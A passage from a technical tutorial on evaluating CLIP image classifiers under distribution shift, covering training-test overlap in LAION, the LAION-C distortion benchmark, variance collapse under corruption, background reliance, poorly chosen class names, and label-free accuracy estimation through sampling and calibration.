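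Similar images do matter when enough of them are removed. When the researchers deleted 50 to 150 million images, starting with those most similar to a test set, accuracy on that set fell much faster than with random deletions. A model trained on only the 100 million images closest to the six test sets averaged 50.7% on them, against 51.1% for one trained on the full LAION-400M. But deleting the closest images sometimes raised accuracy on MNIST and on photographs of house numbers, so they weren't the best ones for every purpose.

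The researchers measured similarity with CLIP's own embeddings, which may have missed some lookalikes. They repeated the measurements with a larger CLIP model and got similar values, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 depending on the test set. A more serious limitation is that the cutoff removes only the images most similar to a test image. After the deletions for ImageNet-Sketch, LAION still had 8.9 million images whose similarity to a test image was at least 90% of the cutoff, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet.

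### Removing a whole style

A year later, many of the same researchers went further and asked how well CLIP would do on drawings and paintings if its training data had none (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*).

They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by texture. Natural images keep fine surface detail, while renditions have flat or simplified textures. They trained classifiers on part of these labels and kept only classifications above a confidence threshold, set so that those kept were right 98% of the time on a held-out sample. Running the classifiers on the 200 million images produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million.

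The test sets needed cleaning as well. The researchers labelled 22 of 1,000 sampled ImageNet-R images as natural and 119 as ambiguous. They filtered out such images and trained CLIP ViT-B/32 from scratch on four collections of equal size. The table gives its average accuracy in percent on the cleaned test sets.

| 57 million training images | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
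| LAION-Natural only | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| LAION-Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| LAION-Natural, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.58 | 42.07 |
| Random selection from LAION | 36.99 | 39.58 |

A model trained on LAION-Natural, which contains no renditions, was less than half as accurate on renditions as one trained on the random selection. The random selection also contains many ambiguous images, which LAION-Natural lacks, so the two training sets differ in more than renditions. A cleaner test replaced 13 million natural images with renditions. Accuracy on renditions rose by 23 points, and accuracy on natural images fell by less than one point.

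The effect was specific to style. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which contain photographs, the model trained on LAION-Natural was as robust as one trained on ordinary LAION data. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, although adding renditions was much more efficient.

All of these models are small by current standards, and nobody has repeated the experiment with billions of images. However, the ratio of restricted to unrestricted model accuracy stayed at around 0.4 on most rendition sets as the training set grew from 4 to 57 million images. This suggests that a larger collection of photographs is less likely to close the gap, although it still could.

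### How both results can hold

The 2023 experiment deleted the training images closest to the test images, and accuracy on sketches fell by 5 to 6 points. The 2024 experiment removed the whole style, and accuracy on renditions fell by more than 20. (The sizes of the training sets and the test images differ, so the two losses aren't directly comparable.)

The results are consistent because the first experiment left most renditions in place. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their 2024 style classifiers on the 2023 collection after all six sets of deletions, at least 6.4% of the images, or about 12 million, were still renditions, compared with at least 7.9% before the deletions. The deletions removed a dog sketch that closely matched a test image, for example, but left less similar dog sketches, as well as sketches of cats and chairs. CLIP evidently needs plenty of examples in the same general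 style as the test images, but not a close match for each one.

So the 2023 paper's answer to its question holds, but its result isn't evidence that CLIP can recognise images in a style absent from its training data. It's also unclear whether CLIP could recognise a sketched dog after training on photographs of dogs and sketches of other things, since neither experiment isolated that case.

CLIP's exposure to web cartoons raises its score on ImageNet-R, and it also helps a company that sorts ordinary cartoons. Near-duplicates of test images in the training data, however, raise the score without helping on the company's new images. Both are a concern for a user with thermal images, because a score on drawings may depend on experience that CLIP lacks with thermal images.

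### Distortions designed to be new

Noise, blur and compression are also common on the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION for the names of the corruptions in ImageNet-C and easily found images with similar damage. They argue that ImageNet-C no longer tests how a web-trained model copes with something new, and they built a replacement from six deliberately artificial distortions:

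- Mosaic replaces small tiles of the image with other pictures of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the image sideways and separates its colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the image as short, bent line segments.
- Geometric shapes covers it with overlapping circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

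The images come from ImageNet's validation set, grouped into 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and tool. Each class has 273 images, and each image appears with six distortions at five intensities, for a total of 131,040 test images. The strongest intensity was meant to reduce either people or a ViT-B model to guessing.

To compare LAION-C with LAION itself, the researchers used the Fréchet inception distance. This takes the features that a network computes for each image and compares their means μ and covariances Σ in the two collections:

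$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

With features from a CLIP model, the distance to LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. LAION-C is therefore further from typical web images, though an average distance can't rule out that LAION contains some mosaics or glitch art. The researchers also cite the lower accuracy of models on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence because a familiar distortion can still destroy most of the information in an image.

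They tested 58 vision models, many of them trained on web data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. They also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which answer questions about images, on a sample of 48,000 images. The prompt listed the 16 classes. For comparison, 19 people completed 600 trials each. In each trial, they saw an image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a class.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five intensities. EVA-G is the vision model with the highest overall score. The last two columns show ViT-H, a large Vision Transformer, before and after fine-tuning on about 336,000 training images with these same distortions. Its overall score after fine-tuning is calculated from the six rows.

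| Distortion | Best human | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | EVA-G | ViT-H before | ViT-H after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 58.0 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 48.8 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Glitched | 78.7 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 70.8 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Vertical lines | 55.3 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 53.6 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 40.4 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 81.0 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 35.7 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 53.4 | 24.6 | 67.4 |
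| Luminance checkerboard | 63.4 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 97.2 | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Overall | 55.2 | 54.1 | 50.2 | 67.5 | 57.3 | 87.7 |

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro both scored higher overall than the average person, who scored 47.0%. Both models are 2024 versions, so their scores don't show how well current models would do. EVA-G beat the best human score by 12 points. Each person seems to have seen only two of the six distortions, so the best human score combines the best results of different people.

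Models had their largest advantage over people where something covered the object or changed its brightness. At the highest intensity, stickers hide about 92% of the object, and the researchers suspect that models use whatever background remains visible. If so, a correct answer may not mean that the model recognised the object. The models and people also made rather different mistakes, with agreement no higher than about 0.45 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means errors on exactly the same images.

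Fine-tuning showed that the distorted images still contained enough information to classify most of them. For example, ViT-H's accuracy on mosaics rose from 45.2% to 80.6%, while its accuracy on undamaged images fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. The low scores before fine-tuning were therefore largely failures of the model. Li and colleagues advise against training on LAION-C to improve robustness, since its distortions would then no longer be new to the model.

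These results are better evidence of generalisation than CLIP's score on ImageNet-R, because the models were probably trained on few images like these. EVA-G handles the checkerboard well but misclassifies about half of the mosaics, so success on one unfamiliar distortion is a poor predictor of success on another.

### Is ImageNet-C nearly solved?

Li and colleagues describe scores on ImageNet-C as saturating, with average accuracy near or above 60% in their tests. Huang and colleagues measured only 25.5% for CLIP ViT-B/16, but their test differed from Li and colleagues' in almost every respect except the name.

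| | Tests for LAION-C | CLIP test by Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 16 | 1,000 |
| Severities | All five | Highest only |
| Models | A range, including much larger ones | ViT-B/16 |
| Fine-tuned on ImageNet | Yes, for the web-trained models | No |

With 16 classes instead of 1,000, random guessing is right 6.25% of the time rather than 0.1%, and mistaking one dog breed for another isn't an error. Averaging over all severities includes many lightly damaged images. Fine-tuning raises accuracy on undamaged images too. A fine-tuned ViT-B/16 in the LAION-C tests scores 85.5% on undamaged ImageNet, while zero-shot CLIP scores 66.7%, though the two models also had different earlier training. Model size matters too. Maharana and colleagues gained 15 points on ImageNet-C by moving from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14.

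The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues also list 40 models that reach at least 60% on ImageNet-C with all 1,000 classes. No published test changes these factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes. If a task has a similar number of classes, someone using plain CLIP ViT-B/16 on badly damaged images should expect accuracy closer to 25% than 60%.

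The low score also shows that having seen similar images in training does not fully explain a model's accuracy. Blurred and noisy pictures are common on the web, so CLIP very likely trained on many of them, but it still loses most of its accuracy under severe corruption.

### Checking one's own test images

When the training set is open, a nearest-neighbour search can find test images that the model has probably met before.

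1. Compute an embedding for every test image and every training image with the same network. A copy-detection network such as SSCD is best for finding altered copies. CLIP and SigLIP also find images with similar content and style.
2. For each test image, record the most similar training image.
3. Choose a cutoff and flag the test images whose nearest neighbour is closer than that.
4. Look at the flagged pairs.
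5. Compute accuracy with and without the confirmed duplicates.
6. Look at the nearest neighbours of a random sample of the other test images, and note whether they share its style.

The cutoff depends on the network and the kind of images. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) sampled 5,000 of the 1.85 million medical images in the training set, measured the distance from each to its nearest neighbour among the rest, and set the cutoff at the distance that only 1% of the sample fell below. This gave 0.0180 for one SigLIP encoder and 0.0154 for another. Medical images of one type look so alike that a flagged match could still be either a true duplicate or the same view of two different patients.

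Manually checking flagged pairs can greatly change the overlap estimate. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions for Visually Grounded Understanding* (2026) reports a search that found 1,195 candidate pairs, but manual inspection confirmed only 15 overlapping images among 25,417 test images, or 0.06%. Overlap can also be large. For *ViCLIP-OT* (2026), a Vietnamese image-text model, SSCD with a similarity cutoff of 0.8 flagged 401 of the 558 images in one test set as near-duplicates of training images. *FineVision* (2025), which presents an open training collection, reports a similar comparison against 66 public test sets and also cautions that a flag isn't definitive.

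For example, suppose a model gets 360 of 500 test images right, or 72%. If 40 of those images are duplicates of training images, and the model got 38 of them right, then it scores 322 out of 460 on the rest, or 70%, which is the better estimate for new images. The 95% accuracy on the duplicates doesn't prove that the model memorised them, since they may have been easy.

The last step matters because removing duplicates can still leave training images in the same style as the test images, as the two LAION experiments showed. High accuracy is evidence that the model generalises if few test images have neighbours in the same style, but if most do, it shows that the model handles a familiar style well.

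Outside researchers can't search a closed training set, such as the one for OpenAI's CLIP, for test images. One substitute is to repeat the test with a similar model trained on open data. *Delving into Spectral Clustering with Vision-Language Representations* (2026) did this with models from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. It reports an overlap between training and test images of 1.02% for ImageNet and 0.04% for ImageNet-A. The paper's clustering method worked as well or better with these models, so it probably didn't depend on leaked test images in OpenAI's data. But this evidence is indirect, because the closed training set may contain other images. Estimates of overlap also vary. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-duplicates in LAION-400M for only 0.14% of ImageNet's validation images.

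A more direct safeguard is to test on photographs taken after the model's release, or on private ones that have never been online. The model can't have trained on copies of these, though it may have trained on many images in the same style. Its accuracy on them is a fair estimate of its accuracy on further images from the same source, whether or not the style was in its training data. Unless the training set is open, this result can't support a claim that the model will also handle a style it hasn't trained on.

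## Finding out why accuracy falls

Accuracy can fall for several reasons, which need different remedies. Rewriting the class names, for example, won't help if the loss comes from a dirty lens. One possible cause is an image style missing from the training data. Research has also identified image embeddings that crowd together, embeddings that lose information or turn away from the class text embeddings, reliance on the background, and class names that describe the images poorly.

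### Corruption makes image embeddings alike

CLIP's embedding of a photograph taken in fog reflects the fog as well as the subject. If every photograph has the same fog, all the embeddings become more similar. Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, measured this with two variances. Let **z**ᵢ be the embedding of image *i*, scaled to length 1, **z̄**_c the average embedding of the N_c images in class *c*, and **z̄** the average over all images. With C classes,

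$$V_{\text{between}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \lVert \bar{\mathbf{z}}_c - \bar{\mathbf{z}} \rVert^2 \qquad V_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i \in c} \lVert \mathbf{z}_i - \bar{\mathbf{z}}_c \rVert^2$$

Between-class variance is high when the classes lie far apart, and within-class variance is high when images of the same class differ a lot. Their sum is the total variance. Classification is easiest when between-class variance is high and within-class variance is low.

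Bao and colleagues calculated both variances for CIFAR-100-C, which has 15 corruptions at five severities each, making 76 settings with the undamaged images included. Both variances fell as severity rose for every corruption, which they call variance collapse. Across the 76 settings, accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with between-class variance, 0.94 with total variance and 0.86 with within-class variance.

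The last correlation links tighter classes to lower accuracy, even though tightening alone should make classification easier. The classes also moved closer together, which evidently outweighed the benefit of tightening. The correlations don't prove that the collapse causes the errors, since rising severity could produce both. They also come from a single set of classes, so a between-class variance of 0.1 may not correspond to the same accuracy on another dataset.

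To explain why both variances fall, Bao and colleagues analysed a simplified encoder with two equally common classes. It represents each image by four separate parts, where *s* is the severity of the corruption:

- a class signal, which is **μ** for one class and −**μ** for the other
- d_irr irrelevant features, such as the background, each +1 or −1 at random
- a structured shift s**δ**, such as an overall haze, which is the same for every image
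- d_noise noise features, each +s or −s at random

The encoder then scales the whole vector to length 1. Their Theorem 3.1 gives the two variances for a very large number of images:

$$V_{\text{between}} \to \frac{\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert^2}{D} \qquad V_{\text{within}} \to \frac{d_{\text{irr}} + s^2 d_{\text{noise}}}{D}$$

$$D = \lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert^2 + d_{\text{irr}} + s^2\lVert\boldsymbol{\delta}\rVert^2 + s^2 d_{\text{noise}}$$

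D is the squared length of each vector before scaling. The irrelevant features and the noise average out over a class, so only the class signal separates the two class averages. The structured shift is the same for every image, so it adds nothing to either variance, but it makes D larger, and scaling then shrinks everything else more.

For example, suppose there are 40 irrelevant features, 10 noise features, a class signal ‖**μ**‖² of 10 and a structured shift ‖**δ**‖² of 30. The last two columns give the average cosine similarity between two images.

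| Severity | D | Between-class variance | Within-class variance | Cosine, same class | Cosine, different classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 90 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 210 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

At severity 2, two images from different classes are almost as similar as two from the same class.

Random noise alone would not produce this pattern. With the structured shift set to zero, between-class variance still falls, but within-class variance rises from 0.80 to 0.89. Within-class variance falls only if ‖**δ**‖² exceeds ‖**μ**‖² · d_noise/d_irr, which is 2.5 in this example. Because the measured within-class variance fell, Bao and colleagues infer that real corruptions add a large common component to the embeddings.

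The theorem depends on strong simplifications. It treats the four parts as separate and assumes the class signal is equally strong at every severity, though heavy blur presumably weakens it. It also omits the learned shift and mean subtraction from the encoder's last normalization layer, and sets every learned scale to 1.

The theorem is about variance and doesn't by itself explain a loss of accuracy. In this model, D is the same for every image, so dividing by it makes the prediction less confident but leaves the predicted class unchanged. An error also requires the haze or noise to be closer to one class's text embedding than to the other's. For example, fog that slightly resembles "polar bear" would shift predictions for other animals towards that class.

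You can test for variance collapse by computing both variances on labelled images from the deployment and from a reference set. Each class needs several images, because with only one, the class average is that image and the within-class variance is zero. Without labels, the total variance is a reasonable substitute. If embeddings have length 1 and classes are equally common, it equals 1 − ‖**z̄**‖², so you need only the average embedding, **z̄**, to compute it.

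The two sets need the same mix of classes, because a week of only heron images would also make the embeddings more alike. Adding the suspected damage to the reference images is a cleaner test, because the subjects stay the same. Bao and colleagues' adaptation method, Mint, tries to raise between-class variance using pseudo-labels.

### Lost information and drift from the text

Adachi, Yamaguchi and Hamagami (2025), in *Uniformity First*, looked at how evenly the image embeddings spread over the sphere of vectors of length 1. Their measure, the uniformity loss, averages over pairs of images:

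$$\text{uniformity loss} = \mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(-\lVert \mathbf{z}_1 - \mathbf{z}_2 \rVert^2\right)\right]$$

It equals 1 if all embeddings coincide and is lower when they spread out. Spread-out embeddings can preserve more information about which image each came from.

They also used the earth mover's distance to measure the modality gap, which is the distance between the image embeddings and the class text embeddings. The earth mover's distance is the smallest average distance that one set of points would have to move to match the other.

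The table gives their results for a CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on LAION, with ImageNet-C at the highest severity.

| Measure | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C, all 15 corruptions | ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 66.97 | 32.91 | 74.36 | 23.06 | 6.02 |
| Entropy | 0.748 | 1.220 | 0.595 | 2.395 | 3.773 |
| Uniformity loss | 0.513 | 0.538 | 0.500 | 0.715 | 0.855 |
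| Modality gap | 1.291 | 1.333 | 1.348 | 1.311 | 1.299 |

If every pair of images had the same cosine similarity, a uniformity loss of 0.513 would correspond to a cosine of 0.67, and 0.855 to a cosine of 0.92. The noisy images are therefore much harder to tell apart. Accuracy on ImageNet-A is about half that on ImageNet, but the uniformity loss barely changes, so the model can still tell those images apart and misclassifies them for some other reason. This makes uniformity useful for distinguishing corruption from other causes of accuracy loss.

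The modality gap is much less informative. Gaussian noise reduces accuracy to 6%, but the gap is almost the same as on undamaged images. ImageNet-R has the largest gap in the table and also the highest accuracy, though its 200 classes make the task easier.

Zeng, Bao and colleagues (2026) used a different measure in *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* and did find that image embeddings drift from the text embeddings. They measured the angles between the main directions in which the image embeddings vary and those in which the class text embeddings vary. The angles grew as the shift became stronger and were larger for wrong predictions than for correct ones.

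They also measured semantic concentration, their term for how much of each image embedding lies in the directions covered by the class text embeddings. It fell under stronger shifts and was lower for wrong predictions. If that share falls from 30% to 15% (invented figures), less of the embedding can help distinguish one class from another. This fits the model in *Mint*, where the class signal becomes a smaller share of the embedding, but two of the researchers worked on both papers, so it is not independent confirmation.

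The two findings about drift are compatible because a set of image embeddings can turn or flatten without moving further from the text embeddings. The earth mover's distance depends on how far apart the two sets are, while the angles depend on how the image embeddings are arranged. The evidence that corruption changes the direction of the image embeddings is stronger than the evidence that it moves them further from the text.

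It is less clear whether the missing information can be recovered. Adachi and colleagues point out that the encoder receives only the damaged image, so its embedding can't contain more about the original than that image does. But the encoder may also miss information that the damaged image still has, as the gains from fine-tuning on LAION-C's distortions showed. Measuring uniformity can't settle this either, because embeddings could spread out in ways unrelated to the classes.

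### Naming the corruption in the prompt

Adachi and colleagues found that naming an image's corruption in the prompt slightly lowered average accuracy on ImageNet-C, from 23.06% with the plain prompt to 22.70%. Their prompts had the form "a photo of a dog corrupted by fog". For each corruption, they had GPT-4o write ten synonyms of its name and averaged the resulting text embeddings. Accuracy rose by no more than 0.6 points on any corruption. Averaging 80 general templates raised accuracy to 23.97%, still far below the 66.97% on undamaged images.

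One explanation is that CLIP hasn't learned what the corruption names mean. When tested on naming the corruption instead of the object, it was right 23.5% of the time, compared with 6.7% for random guessing among 15 corruptions. It identified impulse noise only 0.2% of the time. But it identified fog 79% of the time, and naming the fog still lowered object accuracy from 34.4% to 33.4%.

Vocabulary can't fully explain the fall in accuracy. The words added to the prompt are the same for every class, so they probably move all the class text embeddings in a similar direction and leave the differences between classes mostly unchanged. A prompt also can't add information to the image embedding.

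However, describing the shift does help with unusual poses. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) tested three CLIP models on photographs of rotated objects. Twelve prompts that described the object as flipped gave higher accuracy than 80 general ones. For objects within 10 degrees of upright, the twelve prompts did worse than the 80, though still better than a single prompt. A rotated photograph keeps its detail, which may be why better wording works there. The experiment is easy to repeat on a labelled sample, but a small gain from several templates isn't evidence that the description itself helped, so a fair comparison uses an equal number of general templates.

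### Reliance on the background

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built the CounterAnimal dataset to measure how much CLIP depends on backgrounds. They chose animals from ImageNet's class list and collected 300 to 800 recent photographs of each from iNaturalist, a site for sharing wildlife observations. They removed unclear pictures and labelled the backgrounds by hand, using 14 labels such as snow, water and sky.

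They then ran one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the easy group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the hard group. The finished set has 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees.

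The table gives accuracy in percent for this model and others, with all 1,000 ImageNet class names as candidates.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to build the set | LAION-400M | 67.13 | 36.95 | 30.18 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.11 | 52.17 | 20.94 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's | 73.08 | 56.56 | 16.52 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 85.38 | 70.28 | 15.10 |
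| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.29 | 79.90 | 9.39 |
| VGG-11 | ImageNet | 73.37 | 56.12 | 17.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 84.97 | 74.98 | 9.99 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.12 | 81.47 | 7.65 |

Accuracy fell most for the model used to define the groups, partly as an artefact of that choice. But all the other CLIP models lost between 9 and 24 points, so the drop isn't specific to one model.

Larger models lost less accuracy. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the drop shrank from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for the much larger ViT-bigG/14. Moving from LAION-400M to the larger LAION-2B reduced the ViT-B/16 drop by less than a point. Careful filtering helped more than adding data, as a ViT-B/16 trained on DFN-2B, a heavily filtered collection, lost 14.4 points.

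Wang and colleagues conclude that models trained on ImageNet are more robust to these backgrounds than CLIP. The comparison favours the ImageNet models, the reverse of the problem with ImageNet-A, because CounterAnimal uses backgrounds on which a CLIP model did badly. The ImageNet models' advantage also varies when the models compared have similar scores on the easy group. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 does as well on the hard group as VGG-11, but OpenAI's ViT-L/14 is almost 5 points behind the ImageNet ViT-B/16.

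Their theoretical explanation is that CLIP learns to use any image feature that predicts the text. If nearly every caption about polar bears comes with a picture of snow, snow helps match images to captions. They proved this for a simple model with linear encoders, one object feature and one background feature. They also fine-tuned CLIP on images of nine classes, each usually shown against a background of one particular colour. Training with CLIP's own loss made the model no more robust than ordinary supervised training did, even when the captions named the background colour.

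A serious objection to CounterAnimal is that its two groups differ in more than background. For example, a vulture is usually flying when photographed against the sky but perched when photographed in a tree. *Concept Regions Matter* therefore examined which parts of each image CLIP ViT-B/16 relied on. It groups similar patches of the image, blocks the model's attention to one group at a time, and measures how much the similarity to the predicted class falls. It counts an error as background-driven if the most important regions overlap mainly with the background.

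On CounterAnimal, CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the proportion of background-driven errors was similar, at 6.23% and 7.26%. If these are shares of all errors, the background accounts for about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference. About 60% of all errors on the dataset were confusions between animals that look alike, such as jaguar and cheetah.

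This weakens but doesn't refute the claim that backgrounds explain the gap. When two species look similar, a small contribution from the background can decide which one the model predicts, even if the animal contributes more. The method would still attribute any resulting error to the animal.

Changing only the background is a more direct test. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports such a test on Waterbirds, which shows the same birds on land and on water. CLIP classified 88.3% of waterbirds correctly on water and 70.1% on land, a drop of 18.2 points. For landbirds, accuracy fell 8.6 points, from 99.1% on land to 90.5% on water. This is good evidence that the background affects accuracy, at least when the task is to distinguish two groups that differ in habitat.

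*Concept Regions Matter* introduces COVAR, a benchmark made by using an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 different settings. CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower on these images than on the original photographs. The loss ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. The editing may also have altered the objects or left visible flaws, so the change of background may not account for the full loss.

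Shrinking the object lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 further, from 52.2% on the edited images to 25.0%, and raised the share of its errors driven by the background from 15.6% to 33.9%. Changing the viewpoint reduced accuracy almost as much, to 26.1%, but raised that share only to 16.8%. So a distant animal makes background errors more likely, while an unusual angle mostly causes other errors.

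*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for background reliance that requires no training. A segmentation model outlines each object in the image. The method turns everything outside one outline grey, crops the image to the object, enlarges it and classifies the result. Accuracy on Waterbirds came close to 100%. However, one of the paper's two ways of choosing the right outline uses the true label, which isn't available in deployment, so its results overstate the accuracy to expect in practice.

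For a diagnosis, a person can choose the object outlines without looking at the model's predictions. It is best to grey out the background first, then crop in a separate step. An accuracy gain from greying out points to the background as a cause, and a further gain from cropping suggests that the object was too small.

### Class names that describe the images poorly

Accuracy can be low even on clear photographs with ordinary backgrounds if the class names describe them badly. In Huang and colleagues' tests, CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 23.76% on Aircraft and 42.02% on EuroSAT's satellite images. Random guessing would give 1% and 10%, so the names are only somewhat useful.

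The likely reasons differ between aircraft variants and EuroSAT. Aircraft variants have names such as "737-300" and "737-400", which don't describe what the aircraft look like, and web captions probably seldom mention the small visible differences between them. EuroSAT uses ordinary words such as "river" and "pasture", but most web photographs captioned with those words were taken from the ground. The template "a photo of a river" also fits a satellite image poorly.

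Class names also cause errors on ImageNet. *From What to How* (2025) searched for internal features of CLIP that contributed unexpectedly strongly to confident predictions, then inspected them by hand. It found more than 220 failure cases of four kinds: words with two meanings, such as "crane"; compound names, such as "Egyptian cat"; writing inside the image; and misleading visual associations. CLIP resisted misleading associations better than linear classifiers did, but it was much worse with ambiguous names and with writing in images. Larger models did better, and more detailed prompts helped, especially with writing.

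A low score doesn't prove that the names are at fault, because the image encoder may be unable to tell the classes apart. The following test separates the two explanations:

1. Split a labelled sample into two halves, with every class in both.
2. Average the image embeddings of each class in the first half.
3. Classify the second half by the closest class average instead of the closest class text embedding.

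Suppose the class names give 42% accuracy and the class averages give 85% (invented figures). The embeddings then contain enough information to separate the classes, but classifying with these names doesn't use it well. If both give about 25%, new names are unlikely to help. Class averages normally do somewhat better than names because they come from labelled examples of the task, and running the same test on the reference set shows how large a gap to expect.

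Labelled examples help less when the images are corrupted. Adachi and colleagues tried methods that learn from 1, 5 or 10 labelled corrupted images per class, and these sometimes did worse than plain CLIP. Poor embeddings would explain this, although one image per class is very little to learn from in any case.

If the class names cause the drop in accuracy, the easiest fix is to rewrite them, for example as "a satellite photo of a river". Some test-time adaptation methods instead build class averages from earlier unlabelled test images.

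### A diagnostic order

These checks need a labelled sample from the deployment and a reference sample with the same classes in the same proportions.

1. Look at about 100 misclassified images next to their predicted classes. Wrong labels, classes missing from the list and writing in the image are easy to spot. Correct these and measure accuracy again.
2. Compute 1 − ‖**z̄**‖² for both samples. If it is clearly lower for the deployment images, suspect corruption. Add the same kind of damage to the reference images and check that accuracy falls by a similar amount.
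3. If the variance is about the same, compare the class names with class averages. A much larger gain than on the reference set points to the names or the template.
4. If the averages gain little, grey out the backgrounds and then crop to the objects, measuring accuracy after each step.
5. If nothing has recovered the loss, look for an unfamiliar style or viewpoint, and run the same sample through a larger or different encoder.

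Several causes can be present at once, as when satellite images are hazy and the class names are also poor. After one cause is corrected, the remaining checks should be repeated on the same images. The paired comparison described earlier shows whether the correction made a real difference.

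## Estimating accuracy when there are no labels

Images in deployment normally arrive without labels, so nobody can count the model's mistakes directly. The most reliable remedy is to label a small random sample. Researchers have also developed estimators that use only the model's outputs on the new images, but each depends on an assumption that can't be confirmed from those images alone.

### Labelling a random sample

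Suppose someone draws 400 images at random from a deployment, labels them and finds that the model got 228 right, or 57%. The earlier interval formula gives ±4.9 points, so the model's accuracy on the whole stream is probably between 52% and 62%. If it scored 67% on a large reference set with the same classes, the 10-point loss is almost certainly real. If the 67% also comes from only 400 images, the interval on that loss is ±6.7 points.

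Solving the formula for the number of images gives the sample size needed for an interval of ±*h*:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, a(1-a)}{h^2}$$

If accuracy is 57%, estimating it to within ±5 points takes about 380 labelled images, ±3 points takes 1,050 and ±1 point takes 9,400. The accuracy *a* is unknown before labelling, but setting it to 0.5 gives the largest sample that could be needed. The size of the stream hardly matters, so about 400 images are enough for ±5 points whether the stream has ten thousand images or a million.

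The formula assumes independent random draws from the whole period of interest. If a wildlife camera takes bursts of four nearly identical pictures and the sample consists of whole bursts, 400 images provide only about as much information as 100 independent ones, and the interval widens to ±9.7. Labelling the images on which the model is least confident helps find mistakes, but it would make the accuracy estimate too low.

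### Average confidence and calibration

The simplest label-free estimator uses the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to the class it predicts. Averaged over *N* images, this gives an estimate of accuracy:

$$\widehat{\text{acc}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_c \, p_c(x_i)$$

Average confidence is a correct estimate of accuracy if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence should be correct.

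The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into *M* bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin *B*ₘ, weighted by the bin's share of the *N* images:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \, \big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose 600 predictions have a mean confidence of 90% and are right 80% of the time, while another 400 have a mean confidence of 50% and are right 55% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points. Average confidence is 74% and accuracy is 70%, so using average confidence to estimate accuracy gives an error of 4 points. This error can never exceed the ECE, and it is smaller here because the first group's overconfidence and the second group's underconfidence partly cancel.

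In the earlier example of the dog photograph, doubling CLIP's temperature τ from 0.01 to 0.02 would lower the confidence in "dog" from 87.6% to 69.0% without changing the prediction. Temperature scaling means choosing the temperature that best matches confidence to accuracy on labelled reference images, but that temperature may be wrong for shifted images.

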